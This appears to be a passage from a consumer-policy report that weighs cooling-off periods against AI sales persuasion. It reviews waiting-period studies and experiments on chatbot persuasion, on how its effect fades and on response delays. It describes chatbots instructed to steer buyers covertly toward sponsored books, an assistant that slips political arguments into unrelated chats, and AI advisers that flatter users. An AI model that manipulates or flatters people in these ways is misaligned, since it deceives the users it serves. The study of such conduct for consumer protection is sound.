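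Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues (2009) reviewed the earlier research in *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion*. The clearest effects were in Mississippi, which required women to attend counselling in person at least 24 hours before an abortion. After the law took effect, fewer Mississippi women had abortions, but more travelled to other states for them, and a larger share of abortions took place in the second trimester.

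In 2015, Tennessee began requiring two visits at least 48 hours apart for an abortion. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared Tennessee with states that made no such change. They estimated that the law increased the share of abortions in the second trimester by 53% to 69%. The total number of abortions also seemed to fall, but that result was less certain. Because the study covers a law in only one state, its estimates could also reflect other changes there.

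A compulsory wait can also last much longer than the legal minimum. Sarah Roberts and colleagues (2016) followed women in Utah, which required a 72-hour wait, and found that an average of eight days passed between the counselling visit and the abortion. Of the 309 women who completed the follow-up, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Some of those 8% had been unsure at the first visit, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have decided the same way without the wait.

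*Cooling off or Burdened?* (Myers, 2021) provides the most informative comparison, covering abortion waiting periods across many states. Where the law made women travel to a clinic twice, the abortion rate fell by about 9%, second-trimester abortions rose by about 19% and births rose by 1.5%. Where women could start the wait without an extra trip, Myers found little effect. If time to reflect had caused the fall, abortion rates should have fallen in those states too, so the extra trip, with its cost in travel, childcare and lost wages, is the more likely explanation.

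An effortless wait might still help the saver. Most women seeking an abortion have made up their minds before they contact a clinic, whereas she formed her wish to buy the fund during a fifteen-minute chat. But the comparison shows how a badly designed delay could appear to work. Suppose two companies each impose a seven-day wait. One then lets customers confirm with a single tap, while the other makes them phone an office that opens only during working hours. If the second company loses three times as many sales, the additional losses come from the phone call, since both groups had the same time to think. Those losses will fall most heavily on people who cannot leave work to call.

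## Experiments on delayed and revisable decisions

The abortion studies could separate the effects of time and effort only because state laws happened to differ, but an experimenter can vary the two deliberately. None of the following experiments involved an AI persuader, and most involved no persuader. They can show how people use time and what happens when people do nothing, but not how quickly the effect of a sales pitch fades.

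### The same silence, opposite results

Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University compared a right to cancel with a confirm-later rule directly. An Australian consumer group commissioned the experiment and described it in a submission to a government review, the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Australian Consumer Law Review* (2016). The researchers offered 759 people online either $2, or $1 plus a chance to win $25. They then assigned the 240 people who chose the gamble at random to four groups of 60:

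- The control group simply received the gamble.
- The cancellation group had 48 hours to switch to the $2.
- The prompted group received an email within 48 hours asking them to confirm the gamble, and anyone who did not confirm got the $2.
- The unprompted group had to email the researchers within 48 hours to confirm, and anyone who stayed silent got the $2.

All 60 people in each group chose the gamble and then did nothing further. Those in the cancellation group kept the gamble because nobody switched, while those in the unprompted group ended up with the $2 because nobody confirmed their choice.

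Published accounts disagree about what 30% of the prompted group did. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) reports that 30%, or 18 people, changed to the $2 when asked, which the centre took as a sign that they preferred it. But according to the centre's submission and the later report *Knock it off!*, 30% actively confirmed the gamble. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* reports only that around 30% responded when contacted. The full results were still unpublished a year later.

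The second version fits the rules of the experiment better, since anyone who wanted the $2 could get it by ignoring the email. The difference matters for policy. If 18 people switched, the email brought out regrets that a right to cancel had not. If 18 people confirmed, the email let them keep their gamble, and the other 42 lost theirs by not confirming, whether or not they still wanted it.

Either way, the stakes were so small that few people would bother to send an email to exchange one reward for the other. We also don't know that anyone should have switched, because the gamble was worth more than $2 on average if the chance of winning was above 4%. And with only 60 people in the group, zero cancellations is compatible with a true cancellation rate of up to about 5%, which is higher than most of the sellers in Sovern's survey reported.

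The confirm-later rule that Harrison and the Consumer Action Law Centre recommend would also stop the seller from contacting the buyer during the wait. The unprompted group had this kind of rule, and all its members lost the option they had chosen. *Knock it off!* acknowledges that such a rule might block purchases people want, though they may be more willing to confirm something they value more than a small gamble. It proposes a trial with solar panels. A reminder from someone other than the seller might solve much of the problem. If the saver's bank asked her on day seven whether she still wanted the fund, she would not have to remember the deadline or hear the pitch again.

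People sometimes allow for their own inertia before they sign up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper subscriptions that either renewed or ended automatically. Many readers were inert, but most had expected to be. Automatic renewal made money for the newspaper in the short term, but it reduced take-up by 35% and the total number of subscribers over 20 months by 23%.

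A subscription that ends unless the reader acts works much like a confirm-later rule. The newspaper's results suggest such a rule could make some customers more willing to sign, which would offset some of the business sellers lose when customers forget to confirm. This effect depends on customers noticing the terms. Newspaper readers have probably seen automatic renewal before, but the saver has no experience of five-year funds and is hearing about this one from a chatbot that is urging her to sign tonight.

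### An hour to think about a chore

Harrison's participants had little reason to think again, but those in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) faced a choice that rewarded some thought. The researchers paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in tables of numbers, at about a minute per table. The workers could do 40 tables in the first of two work periods, or postpone some or all of the work until the second and usually do more in total. On the worst terms, a worker who postponed everything had to do 60. Nobody could leave early by finishing early, so the choice was between some rest now and less work overall.

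Workers who chose as soon as they saw the options decided to do all the work in the first period in 46% of their choices. The share was 73% among workers who saw the options and then waited an hour before choosing.

Two further groups help to explain why. One waited an hour before seeing the options and then chose much like the workers who had not waited, so waiting was not enough unless workers knew what they would be deciding. The other group saw the options and had to choose at once, but for work that would begin an hour later. This closed less than half of the gap, which suggests that the temptation to rest immediately was not the workers' only problem.

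The researchers repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, where nobody could use a phone or ask anyone for advice. Waiting still increased the work done in the first period by 14%, compared with 17% online. After choosing, participants answered trick questions they had not seen in advance. On a standard set of three, those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, and those who had not waited averaged 1.97. Waiting an hour had helped participants with the choice they were thinking about but had not made them more careful in general.

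This suggests that a waiting period should start only when the buyer has all the terms. Britain's 24-hour rule for new crypto customers does nearly the opposite, because it postpones the offer itself. Customers can read about crypto while they wait, but otherwise they resemble the workers who waited without knowing their options. If the saver had the contract, an hour would be plenty of time to work out that leaving the fund early would cost her £1,600.

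Imas and colleagues also tested a one-day wait in a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for flour, a staple food there. It was worth one bag on the first day a customer could use it and one more bag each day after that, up to five. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25% took the single bag, compared with only 9% when they had to wait until the next day to use it.

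Part of that difference may have nothing to do with reflection. Customers with an immediately valid coupon were already in the shop, and might have taken the flour to avoid another trip or because they did not trust the shop to honour the coupon later. Everybody in the waiting group had to come back anyway. The extra trip is less of a concern because most customers visited the shop daily. The laboratory result does not have this weakness.

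Delay may help some people more than others. *A History of Violence*, a paper on a field experiment in the same country, found that people directly exposed to violence were more likely than others to choose a smaller, immediate reward. A wait between hearing about the choice and making it reduced this difference. A regulator looking only at the average effect of a wait could miss a large benefit to those most inclined to decide quickly.

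### A night to think about a price

Economists have tested delay for a different reason, in surveys that ask people what they would pay for something not yet on sale, such as a new water supply. They worry that respondents name generous sums because no money will change hands. Some therefore describe the product one day and return for the answer the next, which they call giving people "time to think".

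In a 1992 study in Nigeria, Dale Whittington and colleagues surveyed people about public taps and private water connections. People who had a night to think offered to pay less than people who answered in a single interview. In 2007, Joseph Cook and colleagues reported a similar fall in Hue, Vietnam, where they asked about vaccines against cholera and typhoid. People with time to think also gave fewer contradictory answers, which suggests that they had thought more carefully as well as become less willing to pay.

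In 2012, Cook and three co-authors combined vaccine surveys from four countries. Giving people a night to think reduced the average amount they said they would pay by about 40%. Someone who valued a vaccine at $10 during the interview might value it at $6 the next morning, and so would no longer buy it at $8. People who had waited were also more certain of their answers, and most had used the time to consult their spouse or other relatives.

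That last finding makes it hard to attribute the benefit to the overnight delay alone. *Effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment*, a South African study of a cash-transfer programme, likewise suggests that time could help people understand their options partly because they can discuss them with their families. The workers in the laboratory experiment improved without talking to anyone, so discussion isn't always necessary. But the saver would probably gain more from asking her sister about the fund than from waiting overnight.

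A lower figure is probably also more accurate here, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 56 studies of ways to reduce this exaggeration, including time to think, and judged that the methods worked overall, with some variation. The saver would be spending real money, so she has less of this exaggeration to lose, and a 40% fall in survey answers does not mean that her enthusiasm for the fund would fall by 40% overnight.

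These surveys also asked only what people would pay for something they did not have, but a buyer with a right to cancel is deciding whether to give up something she already owns. Thinking overnight may not lower the price she would accept for it, especially if she values it more because she owns it, as the people with coffee mugs did.

### When waiting makes people say yes

An angry or suspicious buyer who cools down may accept an offer that she would otherwise have refused. Supporters of cooling-off measures usually imagine the opposite case, in which an excited buyer becomes more cautious.

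Economists have studied delayed decisions with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down unfair offers, such as £2 out of £10, even though accepting would leave them £2 richer. In 2011 Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel had some players wait about ten minutes between seeing an offer and answering it. Players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without the wait, compared with 60% to 80% after it.

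Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz tested a much longer wait of 24 hours in a large online experiment published in 2015. The wait reduced refusals when players were dividing tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash. The longer delay had a less consistent effect, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

These players may have been right to refuse at first. Those who accepted after a wait earned more, but they also let someone treat them unfairly. For the saver, irritation might be useful. If the chatbot pushes too hard, she may close the window in annoyance. If it sends her the same offer the next day, she may have forgotten why she was annoyed and sign. A rule that delays acceptance does nothing to prevent this, so she would also need a rule that stops the company from approaching her again after she has refused.

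Breaks in gambling can also strengthen the urge to keep playing. In a 2016 experiment by Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues, students who had to stop a simulated blackjack game for eight minutes reported a stronger craving to continue than students who had no break. People may want to finish what they have started, and a short interruption can make them more aware of that desire. The students were not regular gamblers losing their own money, and a stronger craving does not necessarily lead to more betting. Still, the result is a reason to measure what people want after a pause as well as whether they pause.

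An upcoming delay can also change what people choose. Nikolov (2020), in *Do Time Delay and Investment Decisions*, asked 350 people in Morogoro, Tanzania, to divide 2,000 shillings, about $1.30, between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option returned the amount invested, and the risky one had an even chance of returning five times that amount or nothing. Everyone decided on the first day and learned the outcome on the same later date, but Nikolov varied when they would invest the money, from immediately to four weeks later.

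Each extra week of delay led people to put about 3% more of the money into the risky option, or about 11% more for a four-week delay, although nobody could change the plan in the meantime and the delay should have made no difference. The larger investment may have been reasonable, because every 100 shillings in the risky option returned 250 on average. But the result suggests a risk in waiting periods where the saver signs tonight and the contract starts later. If the start feels distant, she might commit £20,000 to the fund instead of the £17,000 she would have committed if the money had to leave her account at once.

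### Deadlines and "buy now" offers

Sellers often give buyers less time to decide, the opposite of what a cooling-off law does. In 2010 Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace of University College London studied time-limited offers for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer regulator. Participants in their laboratory experiment could buy from two shops, but had to pay a small fee to visit each one and see its price. When the first shop's price was available only during the first visit, people did worse than when both shops had simple prices that remained available. They were too ready to buy before looking at the second shop.

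This was a small game with invented goods, but it isolates the effect of a genuine deadline, which field studies of high-pressure selling can't do, because no salesperson flattered or frightened the participants. Even a truthful time limit can therefore harm buyers by cutting short their search, so a law that bans only false urgency would leave part of the problem in place. A waiting period addresses this if the seller has to hold the price throughout, as French mortgage lenders do. Otherwise, a company could raise the price of whatever the saver had chosen before she was free to accept it.

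Deadlines also affect whether people do things they want to do. In an experiment that Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy published in 2010, people received a voucher for cake and a drink at a pastry shop. About 31% of those who had three weeks to use it did so, compared with 6% of those who had two months. Other people, asked to predict their own behaviour, thought they would be more likely to use the voucher with the longer deadline.

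People can put off cancelling a contract as easily as eating cake, although cancelling is less enjoyable. The experiment gives some support to the Victorian survey, in which some buyers cancelled only when their time was about to run out. Extending a cancellation period from 14 days to 60 could lead fewer people to cancel if more of them put it off and then forget, but it could still help buyers who need the extra weeks to discover a fault. For a confirm-later rule, a short period for confirming after the wait might work better than an open-ended one if the buyer gets a reminder.

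### What people expect a delay to do

Legislators who choose between these rules have to predict how other people will respond. Grossmann measured such predictions in the experiment with the 25 boxes, one of which wiped out a stranger's winnings. On average, the 2,702 Americans who made the rules thought the stranger should open 9.6 boxes. They expected the stranger to open about 12.2 if the decision was immediate and about 11.1 if the stranger had to wait a day.

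Opening 11 boxes instead of 12 lowers the chance of losing everything only from 48% to 44% and hardly changes average winnings. The rule-makers also did not expect the wait to make the stranger happier with the outcome. Grossmann let some of them impose a one-day wait, and 38.7% of those did. The others declined, although the wait would not have taken up more of the stranger's time, since the survey lasted two days either way.

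Some rule-makers were dealing with a stranger who decided on the first day but could revise the decision on the second. They expected this stranger to open about 10.9 boxes, so they thought a chance to revise would work about as well as a compulsory wait. Harrison's cancellation group had a similar chance, and none of its 60 members used it. The stranger was playing for hundreds of dollars and Harrison's participants for a few, so the rule-makers may have been right about their own case. But a legislator who shared their belief would probably choose a right to cancel over a waiting period, because it inconveniences fewer people.

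Only four people played the game, one under each set of rules, so their choices can't show whether real strangers behave as the rule-makers expected.

### Length of the delay and kind of decision

The delays in these experiments ranged from seconds to weeks. At the short end, Capraro and Cococcioni (2018), in *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments*, asked people in India to divide 20 cents between themselves and a stranger, and doubled whatever they gave away. Some had to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 30. Among the 449 who understood the task, the hurried group gave away 27.9% and the delayed group 28.6%, which is no real difference. Many people in the hurried group took longer than 10 seconds, but the delayed group still took more than twice as long on average.

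| Delay | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or more | Sharing money with a stranger | None detected |
| 8 minutes | Continuing to gamble | Stronger craving to go on |
| About 10 minutes | Answering an unfair offer | Many more people accepted |
| 1 hour | Scheduling tedious work | Fewer people postponed it and did extra |
| 1 night | Saying what a vaccine is worth | Average value fell by about 40% |
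| 1 day | Answering an unfair offer | Fewer refusals for lottery tickets, no change for cash |
| 1 day | Using a coupon that gains value | Fewer people used it at the first chance |
| 2 days with a right to cancel | Keeping a small gamble | Nobody cancelled |

Longer delays did not reliably have larger effects. A ten-minute delay changed how most people answered an unfair offer, while a two-day delay did not lead anyone in Harrison's cancellation group to send an email. The kind of decision seems to matter more than the length of the delay. Time helped most clearly when people already had the facts they needed and could work out the better option, as with the counting tasks. It had the least effect when they had little to gain from thinking again and had to act to change the result.

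The saver could discover the exit charge by reading the contract, but she would have to look elsewhere for the case against the fund. The counting experiment suggests that even an hour's delay before signing could help if she spends it reading the terms. We can't tell from these experiments what would happen if she spent that hour talking to the chatbot, because nobody tried to persuade the participants while they waited.

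## Experiments on AI persuasion: how far it moves choices and how fast it fades

We can estimate how many people would sign the saver's contract that evening much better than how many would still want it two weeks later. Only a few research teams have followed up with participants after weeks or months, and they mostly asked about opinions.

### Five versions of a bookshop

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to a real purchase. In early 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. A random fifth of the books they saw counted as sponsored, so readers who ignored all promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers built five versions of the shop:

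| Version of the shop | Readers who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade without the reader noticing | 40.7% |

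The share of readers who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when a chatbot was instructed to persuade them, but did not clearly change when a neutral chatbot replaced the search page. The pattern held for all five models tested, each from a different company.

Of every 100 readers who talked to the persuading chatbot, 61 chose a sponsored book. About 22 of them would presumably have chosen one on the search page too, so the chatbot steered roughly 39 choices. An ideal cooling-off measure would undo those 39 without affecting the other 22.

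The labels did not reduce the share by a statistically significant amount, though the margins of error allow for a true reduction of up to about 12 points. The researchers also tested the labels in a separate experiment a few weeks after the unlabelled version, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But more than half of the readers who knew that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites another shopping experiment in which people who correctly spotted the steering often picked the promoted option anyway. Telling the saver about the company's instruction might therefore not be enough to protect her.

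The chatbot that hid its intent steered fewer customers, but only 14.6% of its customers noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% for the one that persuaded more openly. A company worried about cancellations might still prefer the hidden version, because fewer of the buyers it steered would discover a reason to cancel.

These figures measure how far the chatbot moved choices, not how much harm it did. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. In the saver's case, the company picks the product it promotes and has a reason to pick the one that earns it the most.

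### A second choice, minutes later

After choosing, every reader could keep the book or swap it for $1. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. At $1, between 30% and 39% of readers kept the book, with no significant differences among the five versions of the shop. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion had created genuine conviction, because readers who met a persuading chatbot kept their books as often as the others did. But the conviction can't have been very strong in any version, since about two-thirds of readers gave up a book worth several dollars for $1.

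The researchers then explained the experiment, told the readers which books the shop had promoted, and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. In the three versions with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 pp. It fell by 3.2 pp with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 pp with the search page, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Roughly 35 in 100 readers had kept their book at first, so a 5 pp fall means about one in seven of them gave it up.

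The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels. They already knew which books were sponsored, so learning that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them probably affected them more than the labels had.

This second choice somewhat resembles the end of a cancellation period, because the readers had made a decision and could now undo it. But it came minutes after the chat, so it tested the effect of new information without a meaningful delay. A saver who hears nothing about her fund for fourteen days, by contrast, has plenty of time but no new information. The experiment doesn't show whether the 5 pp would have grown after a week, as the enthusiasm faded, or shrunk because the readers had become attached to their books.

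The experiment shows that most choices may stand even when cancelling takes no effort, since six out of seven readers kept the book. Two features of the experiment probably made the fall smaller. The figures include readers who had picked an unsponsored book and so had little to regret. Also, readers who now wished they had picked a different book could exchange theirs only for a dollar.

### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

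Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions in most of their experiments. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

In Study 1, ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points relative to the comparison group. The 56 debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved theirs by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved theirs by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In Study 3, 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved their partners by 6.9 points, and the AI systems exceeded that by 5.9. The AI systems' advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited them to human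 speed and length.

A shift of about 13 points was enough to move many people from one side of a question to the other. Among participants in the first two studies who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

In Study 4, participants received a £1 bonus after the chat and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the comparison group, and people who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more.

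The AI system got more people to donate than the canvassers did, and it also got donors to give more. A chatbot might likewise affect both whether the saver signs and how much of her £20,000 she commits. A right to cancel is a poor remedy for committing too much, because it usually applies to the whole contract. If she decided on day five that £5,000 would have been sensible, she would have to cancel everything and start again.

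### Advice that people act on

People ask chatbots about decisions that matter more to them than a £1 bonus. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 British people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

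That figure should be discounted somewhat, because 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice from their chat about hobbies. People may tend to say yes to this question. The researchers relied on self-reports and didn't check whether people had actually seen a doctor or applied for a job. Still, people said they had followed more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the overall share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

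Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote results from a later version of the trial with 6,474 people, in which up to 79% followed the advice. More than 60% again followed high-stakes recommendations.

Nobody had instructed the chatbot to favour a particular answer, so the choices were not steered. Some people may also have followed advice to do what they already intended. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which AI models giving advice were more likely than humans to flatter people and agree with them. The trial found no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking about hobbies, and no sign of lasting harm. A filter blocked the few messages that might have been dangerous.

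The follow-up came at about the time a fourteen-day cancellation period would end, and by then 75.6% of people said they had acted. The figure doesn't show when they acted, which matters for a cooling-off measure. A one-week wait would have given people who acted the next morning time to reconsider, but those who took ten days had already waited longer than the law would have required.

### An assistant that argues in passing

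All of these people had a single conversation with a clear subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an everyday assistant slips arguments into conversations about other subjects. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an assistant they had built. After four weeks, the assistant began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

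Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary), while the single direct conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the direct conversation changed support by 21 percentage points, and the covert arguments changed it by 1 point, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

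Four in ten users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the assistant did bring it up, it typically said 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the direct conversation. But limited exposure does not fully explain the result, because users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

The saver's chat is much more like the direct conversation. An assistant that occasionally praised the fund while helping her with recipes and holiday plans would probably influence her far less. A cooling-off period would also be harder to apply, because there would be no single conversation to count the days from.

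### What is left after weeks and months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their opinion studies to rate the same proposals again. About two-thirds (2,782 people) did, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI persuasion therefore kept about a seventh of its effect, at least as large a share as human persuasion kept, so there is no sign that it fades faster. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the uncertainty range for the remaining AI effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points.

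The researchers gave participants in the charity study another £1 about four and a half months after the first. People who had talked to the AI system no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser. But this was a new decision. Nobody asked the donors whether they wanted their first gift back, which is the choice a right to cancel would give them.

Follow-ups after a shorter time give mixed results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, British adults discussed politics with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations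 to 0.101 after three weeks, so about 60% remained. The three-week estimate is imprecise, and the true share could be anything from about a seventh to all of the effect.

In two other studies the effect did not fade. One is the two-week experiment on moral judgements. In the other, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss the evidence with a chatbot. This reduced their belief by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human.

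| What the chatbot changed | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | All, or slightly more |
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Opinions on political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | All |
| Opinions on policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

The conspiracy study may differ from the others because the chatbot gave people specific reasons to drop a specific claim. Someone who has learned why a story is false doesn't need to remember every detail to keep disbelieving it. This fits the theoretical prediction that time weakens beliefs less than moods. It would be bad for the saver if a false belief about the fund lasted just as long.

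### What would be left after fourteen days

Researchers have barely measured the first two weeks, which is when nearly all cooling-off measures apply. For opinions on policy, we can only estimate what happens in between. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, the steady proportional fading used in the blender example. If a share *R* is left after *T* days, then the share left after *t* days is

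*R*^(*t*/*T*)

At the ten-month follow-up, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, so *R* is about 0.147 and *T* is about 304 days. With these values, about 92% of the effect would remain after 14 days (0.147^(14/304)). With the one-month values, where *R* is 0.40 and *T* is 30.4 days, about 66% would remain (0.40^(14/30.4)).

The gap between 92% and 66% suggests that the assumption is flawed. If the effect kept fading as fast as it did in the one-month study, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The two studies used different models and partly different questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The effect may also fade quickly at first and then more slowly, as memories often do.

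In one hypothetical curve of this kind, 55% of the effect halves every two days and the other 45% halves every six months. This curve fits both results, and the table compares it with the two exponential estimates.

| Assumed pattern | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days | 1 month | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay, based on the ten-month result | 98% | 96% | 92% | 83% | 15% |
| Steady decay, based on the one-month result | 91% | 81% | 66% | 40% | Almost nothing |
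| Fast decay, then slow | 64% | 49% | 43% | 40% | 14% |

If fading does slow down over time, both exponential figures for day 14 are too high. The size of the error depends on how much the effect fades in the first few days, which the follow-ups after a month or more did not measure.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues offers one hint of rapid fading. The covert arguments had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations on people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. The effect was 0.059 for those with an opening in the previous seven days and 0.034 for everyone. Persuasion that wears off within days would produce this pattern. However, the researchers made the comparison after seeing their main results, and people who happened to discuss money or work that week may differ from people who did not. Much of the difference could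 also be chance, because the margins of error are wide.

How long a waiting period should be depends on how the effect fades. If it fades quickly and then slowly, the first week removes about half of the effect and the second only another 6 points, so waiting fourteen days would be little better than waiting seven. If it fades steadily at the one-month rate, the second week removes 15 points, nearly as much as the first, and a longer wait would keep helping.

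Even a large drop in persuasion may change few decisions, because a delay works best on people whom the chatbot only just persuaded. Suppose the saver rates her interest in the fund from 0 to 100 and signs if it is above 50. She starts at 45 and the chatbot adds 13 points, taking her to 58. After a fortnight she would be at about 57, 54 or 51 under the three patterns, so she would still sign in every case, though she wouldn't have signed without the chatbot. A saver who started at 40 would reach 53 and sign that evening. After a fortnight she would be at about 52, 49 or 46, so the wait would stop her under two of the three patterns.

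### From opinions to purchases

All of these estimates assume that a wish to buy something fades like an opinion about policy, but there are reasons to doubt this. People who change their minds about a tax can read and hear about it for months afterwards, mostly from sources other than the chatbot. The saver is unlikely to come across news about her fund unless she looks for it, so her opinion of it could last longer. If she has already signed, she also has a decision to defend, which the participants in these studies did not. And if she distrusted the chatbot at first, the sleeper effect could make its arguments more persuasive over time.

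On the other hand, people may buy partly out of excitement, which opinion questions hardly capture and which could be gone by the next morning. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI persuasion's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information changed people's views more than their actions. After two weeks, a saver might still think well of the fund but no longer want to put £20,000 into it.

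The follow-ups also measured the effect that remained after a conversation had ended, whereas the saver can go back to hers. The eight-week experiment is mildly reassuring about repeated persuasion because its weekly surveys showed no clear build-up, but its arguments were short and rare. None of these studies had people hold several long conversations about one purchase, or gave people who had bought something after talking to a chatbot an easy chance to undo the purchase two weeks later.

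## Experiments on pauses, warnings and slower pace in AI conversations

A waiting period lets the chatbot persuade the user and relies on the effect fading afterwards. A pause during the chat has to work earlier, either by making the conversation less persuasive or by getting the user to think before answering. Researchers have tried slowing the AI down, warning people about it, and making them write something before continuing. They usually measured the results within minutes, so their experiments can show whether these steps weaken persuasion but not whether the protection lasts.

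### An AI held to human speed

In one version of their debating experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a human. Its messages averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds each to send. The restricted AI moved opinions 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI did. It only tied with the debaters, who by then had spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them.

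The unrestricted AI moved people by about 14 points. The restricted version still had roughly 70% of that effect, even though a typical conversation with it included almost ten minutes of waiting.

The experiment doesn't show whether the delay made any difference, because the researchers shortened the messages and slowed them down in the same group. To separate the two effects, they would have needed one group that received long messages slowly and another that received short messages without delay. If the long, slow messages had moved people by 14 points, the word limit would have accounted for the whole difference, whereas a shift of 10 points would have meant that the delay alone was enough.

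There is some indirect evidence that length mattered. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell by about two-thirds. This must be mainly because the messages were shorter, not because of the delay, since people exchanged about as many messages with the slow AI as with the fast one. Across the 13 kinds of persuader in the first two studies, the average number of claims also predicted the persuasive effect very closely. People's ratings of the restricted AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it.

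But the slower pace may have helped too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections, and 92 seconds is long enough to think of one. If length matters, a limit on how much the chatbot can write would protect the saver without making her wait, but if pace matters, she needs the gaps. A rule that required gaps but allowed messages of any length would be easy for the company to comply with and might achieve nothing.

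### What people make of a slow answer

A delay can also change what users think of the chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with an assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each answer. The delay did not change how people used the assistant, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many participants took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. If the saver interpreted delays the same way, a compulsory pause before each message could make the sales pitch look like careful advice.

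In everyday use, this advantage seems to be small or absent. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models. When heavy traffic slowed an answer, visitors were no more likely to prefer it, but each doubling of the wait made them 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. So a slow chatbot may persuade slightly fewer people because more of them leave.

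The same website sometimes displayed a stored answer all at once instead of letting visitors watch the text appear. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared instantly, and visitors more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Watching an answer being written seems to make it more credible. A regulator who wants to slow down a chatbot would therefore have to consider how the text appears as well as how long it takes, since showing it gradually could help the seller.

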